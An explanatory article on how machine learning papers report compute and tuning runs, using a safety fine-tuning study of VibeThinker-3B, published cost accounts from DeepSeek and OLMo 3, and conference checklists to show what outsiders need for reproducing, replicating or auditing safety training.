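# Reporting of compute cost and tuning runs in machine learning papers, and outside audit of safety fine-tuning

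## Compute, tuning runs, safety fine-tuning and audits: the basic terms

In machine learning, a program trains a model by feeding it data, measuring its errors, and adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, to reduce those errors. A paper on a new model or method reports how well the trained model performed. How far a reader should trust the result depends partly on two quantities that papers often leave out: the amount of computing used, called compute, and the number of versions the researchers tried before the one they show. Both matter a good deal when the result concerns safety. AI companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse dangerous requests, and people outside those companies have to judge whether the training worked. They can try to repeat the work or rely on an auditor who has looked at the evidence.

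In November 2026, Latif, Dailey and colleagues made a typical claim in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They took VibeThinker-3B, a small, freely downloadable model that reasons through problems step by step, and trained it further to give less help with harmful requests. They gave the model 200 harmful requests, eight times each, before and after the extra training. The share of responses that gave real help fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.5%.

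Someone thinking of building a product on this model would want to know whether to believe the drop. The paper has a long appendix on how the drop was achieved, so the case shows how much each piece of information helps an outsider and what the appendix leaves unanswered.

### A run and its settings

A training run applies the training procedure once to a starting model and produces a finished one. Latif and colleagues call their procedure ESPG. At each step, it makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, has another model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) grade the copies' answers, and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored well. Researchers must choose a run's settings, or hyperparameters, before it starts.

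| Setting | What it controls | Value in the ESPG run |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far the weights move at each step | 0.0005 |
| Data mix | What the model trains on, and in what proportions | 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests |
| Number of steps | How long training lasts | 300 |
| Anchor strength | How hard the procedure pulls the weights back towards their starting values | 10 |
| Seed | The random choices made during the run | 42 |

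Theory gives little help in choosing most of these values, so researchers try some, look at the results and try others. Each attempt is a tuning run, and the final run is the one that produced the result in the paper. Latif and colleagues list an earlier run with a different grader, some quick technical tests, some aborted runs and two runs of about 100 steps. Those two runs had no effect on the test requests, and the researchers then raised the length to 300 steps. They also tried training sets of six sizes for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method they used as a comparison. The unsafe rates ranged from 23.7% down to 15.2%, and their main comparison uses the 15.2% run. This is not dishonest. Most tuning runs fail or only partly succeed, and they are of little use to a reader who wants a working recipe.

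Even a single run involves choosing which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to keep. The researchers scored each run every 50 steps on 40 separate requests and kept the checkpoint from step 150, where the score peaked.

The seed can change a model's results, even though nobody has a reason to prefer one value to another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the same model fulfilled 73% of a set of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, though some of that gap probably comes from randomness in how the models word their answers. Latif and colleagues trained with one seed per method and report an improvement of 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6. That interval accounts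 for chance in the choice of test requests and in the sampled answers, but not in training. Fraser and colleagues studied other models and ordinary training data, so their nine-point spread does not apply directly here, but it is large enough to make the 5.5-point gain look less certain than its interval suggests.

### From pretraining to safety fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any text and has little tendency to refuse anything. All later training is called post-training. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model to change its behaviour.

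The simplest kind of safety fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 1,000 harmful requests with reasoning about a safety policy and a suitable answer, both generated by the model DeepSeek-R1. Training a model with 8 billion weights on these examples took 40 steps and 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. The model's average safety rate on four tests rose from 55.7% to 94.6%.

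In preference fine-tuning, people or another AI model compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Nobody has to write an example answer. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers describe starting with fine-tuning on safe answers written by trained annotators. They saw early on that the model generalised from these answers, and after a few thousand examples they switched entirely to human preferences.

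In reinforcement learning with a grader, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or, as with VibeThinker, a second language model following written instructions. ESPG also learns from a grader's scores, but it searches by making random changes to the model's weights, whereas reinforcement learning usually calculates the direction in which to change them.

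A later training stage can undo part of the safety gain from an earlier one. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3, a model whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The ordinary chat version did so 3.0% of the time after fine-tuning on examples, 5.3% after training on preferences, and 3.9% after reinforcement learning. A developer who reports that safety training cut harmful answers therefore has to say which checkpoint the figure describes.

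Safety fine-tuning is fine-tuning whose stated aim is safer conduct, such as refusing harmful requests or not deceiving users, whether or not it succeeds. The GRPO run on VibeThinker therefore counts, though it changed the unsafe rate by only 0.2 points. Fraser and colleagues studied training on general questions and answers, which falls outside this definition but made every model they tested substantially more willing to help with harmful requests. An outsider who wants to know how safe a finished model is needs to know about that kind of training too.

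### Reproducing, replicating, auditing

An outsider who doubts the fall from 15.4% to 9.9% might want any of three things, and the terms for the first two have been used inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found six definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" that could not be reconciled, and noted that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, had swapped its definitions of the two terms. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), by the organisers of a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used separate terms for changing the data, the analysis and both. According to *Stability is Stable* (2023), the ACM's current definitions are that a second team reproduces a result with the same data and replicates it with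 data and methods that may differ. The definitions below stay close to that usage.

**Reproduction** means getting the same result again with the authors' own code, data and settings. Latif and colleagues publish code, settings, the grader's full instructions and an account of how they built the training data, but this is not quite enough to reproduce their results. They updated the weights with an installed version of the software that differs from the one in their public archive, and they did not record which exact revision of VibeThinker they downloaded. They acknowledge that a third party can rebuild the update from its equation but cannot inspect the code that produced the numbers. An outsider can recompute the headline percentages from 6,400 saved labels marking each response safe or unsafe, but cannot use those records to check the labelling because they omit the responses.

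Even with a complete archive, rerunning the tests would not give identical scores. In an earlier check, the researchers tested the same saved models twice with the same recorded settings, one answer per request. The GRPO model scored 3 points below the original VibeThinker the first time and 5.5 points above it the second. Anyone attempting a reproduction therefore has to decide beforehand how close the scores must be to count as the same.

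**Replication** is getting the same finding again with an independent implementation or on another model. It relies less on the archive and more on the description, because the second team has to know which ingredients are supposed to matter. The team should also deliberately change some of them. Claude Opus 4.8 graded VibeThinker both during training and on the test, so VibeThinker may have learned to satisfy that one grader. A replication would use a different grader and new requests.

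One such attempt used the STAR-1 data. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained two models on it and scored their safety from 0 to 1. A model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.39, while Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model of a different design, gained 0.02. Granite started out safer and had less to gain, but it also ended with a lower score than the other model. Jia and colleagues suspect that examples written by DeepSeek-R1 work best on models related to it. The finding therefore held on the kind of model where Wang and colleagues had found it, but nearly vanished on another. Even the positive result calls for caution, because the test questions came from AttaQ, which is also one of the 18 sources Wang and colleagues drew on for their training data. Work of this kind is scarce. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls replicability highly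 understudied and describes rewriting a method's code from scratch as labour-intensive.

In an **audit**, an outside party checks a developer's claims against evidence it has examined. (Latif and colleagues use the word more loosely, for their own tests of publicly available models.) *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it. The audits it proposes for leading AI companies include both and rely on non-public information: the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocated its compute, and interviews with staff. Auditors' access to this information varies widely.

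An auditor would not have to train anything to check the 9.9%. Given the trained weights, which Latif and colleagues have not released, the auditor could give the model new harmful requests and have people mark the answers. The auditor would also want the log of every run with its date and test score, which someone reproducing the work would not need.

Work can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. A faithful reproduction would reuse the same 200 requests and the same grader, so it would repeat any flaw in them. An audit might confirm that a company described its training accurately even if nobody else could afford to repeat that training. A failed replication on another model, like the one with Granite, does not disprove the original claim about the original model.

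### What a compute figure tells an outsider, and what a run count tells

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Latif and colleagues put the ESPG run at about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Such a figure is mainly a measure of the resources a run takes. *Please Report Your Compute*, in Communications of the ACM, argues first that publishing it helps reproducibility, because anyone who wants to repeat the experiment or run a similar one learns what hardware and engineering effort to plan for. For the GRPO run, at 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the researchers also logged the time, 5.7 hours on eight graphics processors. That is about 46 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour.

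A reported cost can be incomplete. The ESPG figure excludes the grader, Claude Opus 4.8, a paid service to which the run sent 90,000 responses, some of them twice. The researchers have no record of that bill. The ESPG figure also covers only the final run. The Communications of the ACM article recommends the final-run figure as the primary one, though it grants that counting earlier experiments and tuning would be more rigorous. The remaining compute, used for tuning, failed runs, pilot studies, data generation and testing, is called development compute.

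Two recent papers show how far total compute can exceed what the main runs use. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained models to sort safe prompts from unsafe ones, paid for 109 GPU-hours in all ($88.60), of which the training runs of its main experiment used 45. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) estimates that, for its original experiments, preliminary and other unreported runs took roughly as much compute as the main ones. In both cases, a budget based on the main runs alone would have been too low by a factor of about two.

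The number of tuning runs, or iteration count, indicates how strongly the researchers selected the result they show. If a developer had trained both of the twins that Fraser and colleagues describe and published only the one that fulfilled 73% of harmful requests, every number in the paper would be correct, but readers would still think the method was better than it is. With twenty runs to pick from, they would probably overestimate it more, by an amount that depends on how much the runs vary. Total compute does not reveal this selection, since one long run and a hundred short ones can use the same amount.

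Latif and colleagues give no exact count, but their run history provides some of the same information, which readers could not have learned from the compute figure alone. They tested earlier runs on the same 200 requests that produced the headline figure, and they lengthened training after two of those runs showed no effect. Because the requests had already influenced a decision about the settings, the final score is weaker evidence than a score on 200 unseen requests would have been. They point this out and ask for confirmation on new requests.

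All of this concerns a model with 3 billion weights and a training run that fits on one machine. The Communications of the ACM article estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 80 million times the compute of the ESPG run. Fine-tuning such a model takes far less compute than training it from scratch, but an outsider would first need its weights, and the companies with the most capable models mostly keep those private, along with the training data and code. The question for large models is therefore whether developers publish enough for outsiders to reproduce their safety fine-tuning, replicate its findings or audit their claims about it.

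## How the compute of a training project is counted

A reader can work out much of a project's compute from the number of parameters (the weights in the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Deciding which runs to include is harder than doing the arithmetic, and can change the total more than fivefold.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

When a language model processes a token, nearly every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction, therefore costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which has two jobs at every layer. It works out how the error depends on that layer's weights, so that they can change, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the layer below can do the same. Each job takes about as much arithmetic as the forward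 pass, which brings the total to 6:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

generation FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The lower figure applies whenever a model processes or generates text without being trained. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable models, uses the same ratio between the forward and backward passes on its methods page, *Estimation*. It counts a token again each time it is repeated in training.

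Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of example answers takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a little over 100 times the compute of the ESPG run on VibeThinker.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks. For these models, only the parameters active for a given token should go into the formula. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure about 18 times as high. Reported GPU-hours fit the lower figure. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists roughly 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus-70B, a conventional model trained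 on about as many tokens. It lists 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3, which has almost ten times the parameters and trained on chips of the same generation.

The formula undercounts the arithmetic for long texts. A language model also compares each token with the tokens before it, in a step called attention. These comparisons use no weights, so the formula omits them, and they grow with the length of the text. By Epoch AI's layer-by-layer method, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 does about 2% extra arithmetic on texts of 1,000 tokens and about 60% extra on texts of 32,768. Software that skips the unnecessary comparisons with later tokens roughly halves both percentages.

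LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The formula should still include the frozen weights, because the forward pass runs through all 70 billion of them and the backward pass carries the error back through them to reach added weights in earlier layers. LoRA nearly eliminates only the work of computing changes to the weights, so it takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. With LoRA, the example run would take 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a saving of one third. If the developer had added 100 million weights, counting only those would give an answer more than 400 times too low.

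### From FLOP to hours, dollars and energy

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do each second if it never waited for anything. For Nvidia's H100 this is 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real runs fall well short, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation of large training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 40%, the example run takes

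4.2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 29 H100-hours.

At a rental price of $2 an hour, that is $59.

To estimate energy use, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, multiply the measured power of each graphics processor (GPU) by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, and by 1.2 to include cooling and the building's other needs. Their GPUs drew 560–660 watts during fine-tuning on examples. At 600 watts, a GPU-hour uses about 1.25 kilowatt-hours, and the example run would use 37. The electricity supply of their Texas data centre emits 0.332 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the run would emit about 12 kg there.

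The conversion can also be used in reverse to check published figures. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining DeepSeek-V3. Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives 343 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is plausible. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which Denain and Wu put the peak at 1,513 teraFLOP/s. Utilisation against that peak is 23%. A reader who knows the hours but not the number format could be wrong by half in either direction, so the Communications of the ACM article recommends that researchers state the format.

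### A small project with nothing left out

The developer in the example is unlikely to get the settings right the first time. Forty tuning runs of the same length take about 1,180 H100-hours and cost about $2,360.

Suppose the developer then adds reinforcement learning with a grader. The model writes ten answers to each of 10,000 requests, at 1,000 tokens an answer, which makes 100 million tokens again. A grader of the same size reads them. A frozen copy of the original model reads them too, so that the training can penalise drift from its starting behaviour. Finally, the training updates the weights. (The sum ignores the requests themselves and the grader's short verdicts.)

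Writing the answers needs a separate utilisation figure because the model writes one token at a time and has to fetch its weights from memory at every step. When it reads a long text or trains on it, it can process thousands of tokens at once. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The table uses 10% for writing and 40% for everything else.

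| Work | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning run | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 |
| One reinforcement learning run, of which: | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 88 |
| – writing the answers | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 39 |
| – grading them | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| – comparing with the frozen copy | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| – updating the weights | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 |
| Forty fine-tuning runs | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1,180 |
| Ten reinforcement learning runs | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 885 |

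Writing the answers accounts for a sixth of the operations in a reinforcement learning run but 44% of the time. The whole project takes about 2,060 GPU-hours. The developer might publish a "final run" figure of 118 GPU-hours, which covers everything in the last run of each stage, or 59, which covers only the weight updates. Both figures are accurate, but the larger is about one seventeenth of the total. Even the total omits crashed runs, the safety tests on each candidate model, the production of the example answers and, in a case like VibeThinker's, the fees for a commercial grader.

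Reinforcement learning can be much less efficient in practice than assumed in the table. Morrison and colleagues recorded this stage for the larger reasoning version of OLMo 3, developed by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 18.7 billion tokens of its own answers. By the two formulas, writing those answers and updating the weights took 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation, which is normal for pretraining, would have budgeted about 3,400 H100-hours, but the stage used 95,900. Answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens and some ran to 32,768, so the processors that updated the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for the slowest answers to finish. Attention over such long texts explains some of the remaining gap, and the model may also have written answers that were never used in training.

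### Accounts that developers have published

The best-known cost figure in the field is for a final training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training, a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek states that the total excludes its earlier research and its trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. An outside calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's size, which is close enough to make the reported hours credible but doesn't show how much DeepSeek spent before the final run.

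DeepSeek later built its reasoning model, R1, on the same base. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published the method in Nature and gave the cost in the supplement. The breakdown also appears in the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

- 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, on 512 chips for about 198 hours
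- 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data
- 41,000 for R1 itself, on the same chips for about 80 hours

That makes 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this excludes the roughly $6 million for the base model. It also excludes DeepSeek's first trials of the method, on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, for which DeepSeek gives no hours. The $294,000 is a useful guide for someone who already has the base model and the method, but developing the method would cost more.

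Morrison and colleagues reported that OLMo 3 took 8.34 million H100-hours across its two model sizes. The final runs used 1.49 million of those hours, and the other 82% went to experiments, searches for good settings and failed runs.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | All runs (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 3.2 |
| Further training on selected data, and experiments on data mix | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 40 |
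| Fine-tuning on examples | 21,293 | 299,635 | 14 |
| Preference fine-tuning | 1,947 | 67,269 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 12 |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 8,335,040 | 5.6 |

Safety fine-tuning is part of post-training, where the ratios range from 12 to 35. Reporting only the final run leaves out about two thirds of the compute for pretraining and 97% for preference fine-tuning. Post-training uses little compute compared with pretraining, which may be why developers seldom report it, but most of the experimentation and selection happens there. The ratios do not give the number of tuning runs. They also come from a single institute that was developing new recipes, and a company that reuses an existing recipe might tune far less.

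Development took a smaller share of compute in the Allen Institute's previous account. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) found that development used about as much as the final runs, for models of up to 13 billion parameters and a project centred on pretraining. Morrison and colleagues attribute the higher share for OLMo 3 to its number of stages. A project with only pretraining has one main cycle of experiments, whereas OLMo 3 had at least six. None of these figures includes the 4.9 million hours on AMD chips that the institute used to generate training data, which Morrison and colleagues list separately because an hour on those chips is not equivalent to one on an H100.

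The model's main report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), gives a different figure. It puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. The team used elapsed time instead of a sum of GPU-hours because they considered it more representative of what the training needs. The 56 days include restarts after crashes, the evaluation of checkpoints and about nine days of post-training, during which the team ran each stage several times with different settings. The figure therefore includes some tuning, unlike DeepSeek's, but not the earlier development. At the same price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours for both sizes would cost $16.7 million.

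Outsiders have had to estimate how OpenAI uses its compute from its spending. Epoch AI used press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the $1 billion to get a total of $5 billion for research and development compute. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The largest was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The final runs came to about $500 million, or 9.6% of the estimated total.

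Almost every input is uncertain. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and nobody outside knows how the company separates "training" from "research". But the main conclusion holds even if the inputs are wrong by a good deal. Using the top of every range for GPT-4.5 gives $1.2 billion for that run, which is less than 25% of the $5 billion. Adding the top of the range for every other model, at 30% utilisation and $3 an hour, brings the share to just under 40%.

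Better data became available in January 2026, when two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, though the true figure would be somewhat higher because the total still includes the cost of developing those models.

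Morrison and colleagues treat these shares as support for their own 82%, because the shares imply that 77–90% of spending went to something other than final runs. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because a company's research budget includes work on models it never releases and on ideas unconnected with any model, while the OLMo figure covers one family of models. If experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, as Morrison and colleagues say, a dollar of experiments buys fewer operations, so experiments should make up a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. Denain and Wu interpret the effect this way, but Morrison and colleagues argue that the gap would be wider in FLOP than in dollars.

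Ordinary research papers have begun to publish accounts of this kind too. *LinMix* (2026), on choosing the mix of training data, puts its reported experiments at about 34,000 GPU-hours and the whole project at about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. Development makes up only a third of the total, partly because the paper counts thousands of small trial models among its reported experiments. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) also counts training attempts. The project's logging software held records of 309, which used 17,506 accelerator-hours, including 1,283 for crashed runs and 445 for failed runs. Making predictions with the trained models took at least another 5,585 hours. The count of 309 includes restarts and abandoned versions, so it is an upper limit on the number of distinct tuning runs in those records. The software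 produced this count as a by-product, which suggests that counting runs need not take researchers much effort.

### The Frontier Model Forum's rules

These accounts disagree about what to include because the field has no common standard. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two earlier sets of open guidelines. One is *Issue Brief: Measuring Training Compute* (2024) from the Frontier Model Forum, a collaboration between major AI companies that represents their interests. The brief's rules support proposals that would attach safety duties to models above a certain amount of training compute, and are meant to produce a number that tracks how capable a model is.

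The Forum counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. It accepts either the formula or an estimate from chips and time, and allows any approximation that changes the total by less than 5%. It excludes recomputation, in which developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again. Recomputing everything repeats the forward pass and raises the chip's work from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8, so a developer that counted it would report a third more compute for the same training run. The Forum separately counts models that never trained together, such as a chatbot and its safety filter. When a developer makes several versions from one base model and more than one exceeds a threshold, it has to report only the best of them in a period of, for example, six months.

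The hardware method in the brief multiplies chip-days by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation. At 40% utilisation, it would overstate the example run's compute by a factor of 2.5, well outside a 5% tolerance. However, the Forum describes the formula as more precise and suggests the hardware method mainly for first estimates.

For readers of safety results, the most important rule is the one that excludes discarded versions and branches. In the example project, it removes 39 of the 40 fine-tuning runs and nine of the ten reinforcement learning runs. The exclusion is sensible for the Forum's purpose, since the final model contains nothing directly from the discarded branches, but it lets a developer follow the rules exactly and disclose nothing about tuning.

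The brief also has no explicit rule for compute used to write and grade answers or to generate training data. Epoch AI warns that regulatory counts often miss such work and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), even though both can use a lot of compute and make models more capable. The omission made little difference when pretraining was 90–99% of the total.

### What each unit is good for

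FLOP is the best unit for comparing training runs on different hardware, and anyone who knows the size of the model and the number of tokens can check the count. The Communications of the ACM article calls training time and hardware "not an acceptable substitute". That is reasonable for pretraining, but the OLMo figures suggest otherwise for reinforcement learning, where a FLOP count would have hidden most of the time the processors spent. The ACM article also reports that profilers, the programs that count operations during a run, sometimes count too many or too few, so measuring FLOP directly is not fully reliable.

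GPU-hours are usually more useful than a FLOP count to someone planning to repeat the work, because they include the time chips spend waiting. But they are hard to interpret without the name of the chip. The DynaCell total combines hours on six kinds of Nvidia processor, from the H200 down to the A40, whose peak speeds differ severalfold. Converting that total into FLOP requires knowing how many hours ran on each.

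A figure in dollars can cover every expense, including a commercial grader's fees. But most published dollar figures are GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed price, and that price varies. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* came within about 10% of DeepSeek-V3's reported hours but arrived at $2.9 million instead of $5.6 million, because it assumed a price of about $1.16 an hour. Such a figure estimates what the hours would cost to rent, not what the developer paid, and it leaves out salaries.

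Energy use shows environmental impact, and neither FLOP nor GPU-hours can substitute for it. In the reinforcement learning stage of the 32-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 3, the processors that generated answers and those that updated the weights ran for the same 2,853 hours. The first group used 3,575 kilowatt-hours and the second used 768, because the second spent so much of that time idle. Energy figures also depend on what researchers add to the processors' own consumption. Earlier studies multiplied that consumption only by the building's overhead. With the overheads of the OLMo data centre, that method would give a figure 43% lower than the one Morrison and colleagues use.

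Chiu (2026), in *Position: Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in ML Research*, proposes that papers report total energy, carbon emissions, the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply, the data centre's overhead, and the country or cloud region where the work ran. Conferences would first add optional fields to their submission forms, then publish overall statistics, and finally expect full reporting for large runs. Chiu argues that readers need energy data to assess a claim that a method is efficient, and that free software can estimate the figures to within about 20%. *Position: Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) makes a similar proposal, with lighter requirements for small projects than for large ones.

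Emissions depend on where the computer is. By Chiu's figures, the same 1,000 GPU-hours emit 6 kg of carbon dioxide in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia, so a researcher in Australia would look about thirty times as wasteful for identical work. Chiu proposes publishing energy alongside carbon and restating emissions as if everyone used the same reference grid. The restated figure would be fair to the Australian researcher, but it is just the energy figure multiplied by a constant, so it adds no information. Energy is enough for comparing methods. Local emissions are still worth reporting for anyone who wants to know the actual damage or is deciding where to run the next job.

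Carbon estimates also differ for reasons other than location. With the factors that Morrison and colleagues use, 1,000 H100-hours in Texas emit about 416 kg, more than twice Chiu's figure for Australia, although Australian electricity is more carbon-intensive. The two calculations must assume very different amounts of energy per GPU-hour, so papers need to report the power and overhead assumptions behind a carbon figure as much as the location.

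## Surveys of what papers report

Few research papers report their compute as fully as the developers of OLMo 3 did, although the leading conferences have asked authors about it for years. Two recent surveys measured how many papers report even basic facts, such as which chips the researchers used. To interpret the surveys' figures, readers need to know what the conferences ask for and how much authors can leave out.

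### What conferences ask authors

In 2019, NeurIPS ran a reproducibility programme with three parts: a policy encouraging authors to submit code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist for authors. The checklist covered the range of hyperparameters the authors considered and the computing equipment they used. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which publish much of the research on language models, introduced their own checklist in 2020. It also covered the number of trials in any hyperparameter search.

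The handbook that NeurIPS (2026) gives to authors makes the checklist compulsory. In the paper template, NeurIPS (2026) sets out 16 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and a justification of a sentence or two. The conference publishes the answers with each accepted paper. Question 8 is whether the paper gives enough information about computer resources for others to reproduce each experiment. The guidelines under it make three demands:

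- the type of hardware, with its memory and storage
- the compute for each run and an estimate of the total
- whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example in preliminary or failed runs

The third demand requires authors to state only that there was more, not how much. Authors can also ignore this demand and still truthfully answer "yes" to the question, because the question covers only the experiments in the paper.

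NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist, but answering "no" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection. The template includes a warning that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably for the questions on the paper's main claims and on reproducibility, but not for the compute question. "N/A" can mean "not applicable" or "not available", so authors who kept no records can give the same answer as authors who ran no experiments.

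*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight conferences' rules for reporting compute. ICML, another large machine learning conference, asks for the amount of compute and the type of hardware. ICLR and COLM leave this to an optional reproducibility statement. The ACL conferences share a checklist with more detailed questions about compute than the other conferences ask.

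### Three answers from 2026

Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, answered "no". The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to skip most of the backward passes in reinforcement learning. Osband explains that the experiments were small and ran on a single processor in "minutes to hours", and that the paper gives no hardware types or running times. The reporting is otherwise good, since the results average over 30 seeds in one set of experiments and 10 in the other, and the appendices list the ranges of settings tried. But the method is meant to save compute, and Osband calculates the saving from an assumed ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute instead of measuring time. Readers cannot work out the project's total compute either, because it depends on the time per run multiplied by the number of runs, and "minutes to hours" leaves the time per run uncertain by a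 factor of about 60.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, answered "yes" and itemised their compute. Training 54 small language models took about 907 GPU-hours and testing them took 324. Labelling problems took 17, further experiments took about 266, and retraining 18 of the models as a check took 57. The total is about 1,570 GPU-hours, 58% of it for the original training. They name the chips and, for the main training runs, give the range of times for each model size. They do not state in their answer or their appendix on compute whether preliminary or failed runs used additional compute.

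Robinson (2026), an independent researcher, also answered "yes" in *Causal Edit Serialization*, which trains language models to correct text by editing it in place. The main comparison covers 72 training runs. Robinson gives GPU types, approximate running times, recorded GPU-hours and the fees for commercial models, and states in the answer that the totals exclude further preliminary experiments.

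A tally of checklist answers would group Zhang and colleagues with Robinson, although only Robinson's answer addresses the third demand. Even that answer does not show whether the preliminary work added 5% to the total or tripled it. Surveys based on the papers themselves are therefore more informative than a count of "yes" answers.

### A survey of 6,517 papers

Hao and colleagues carried out the broadest of these surveys. They searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024, using terms such as "large language model". They found 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many applications are built on. They also added rejected and withdrawn ICLR submissions.

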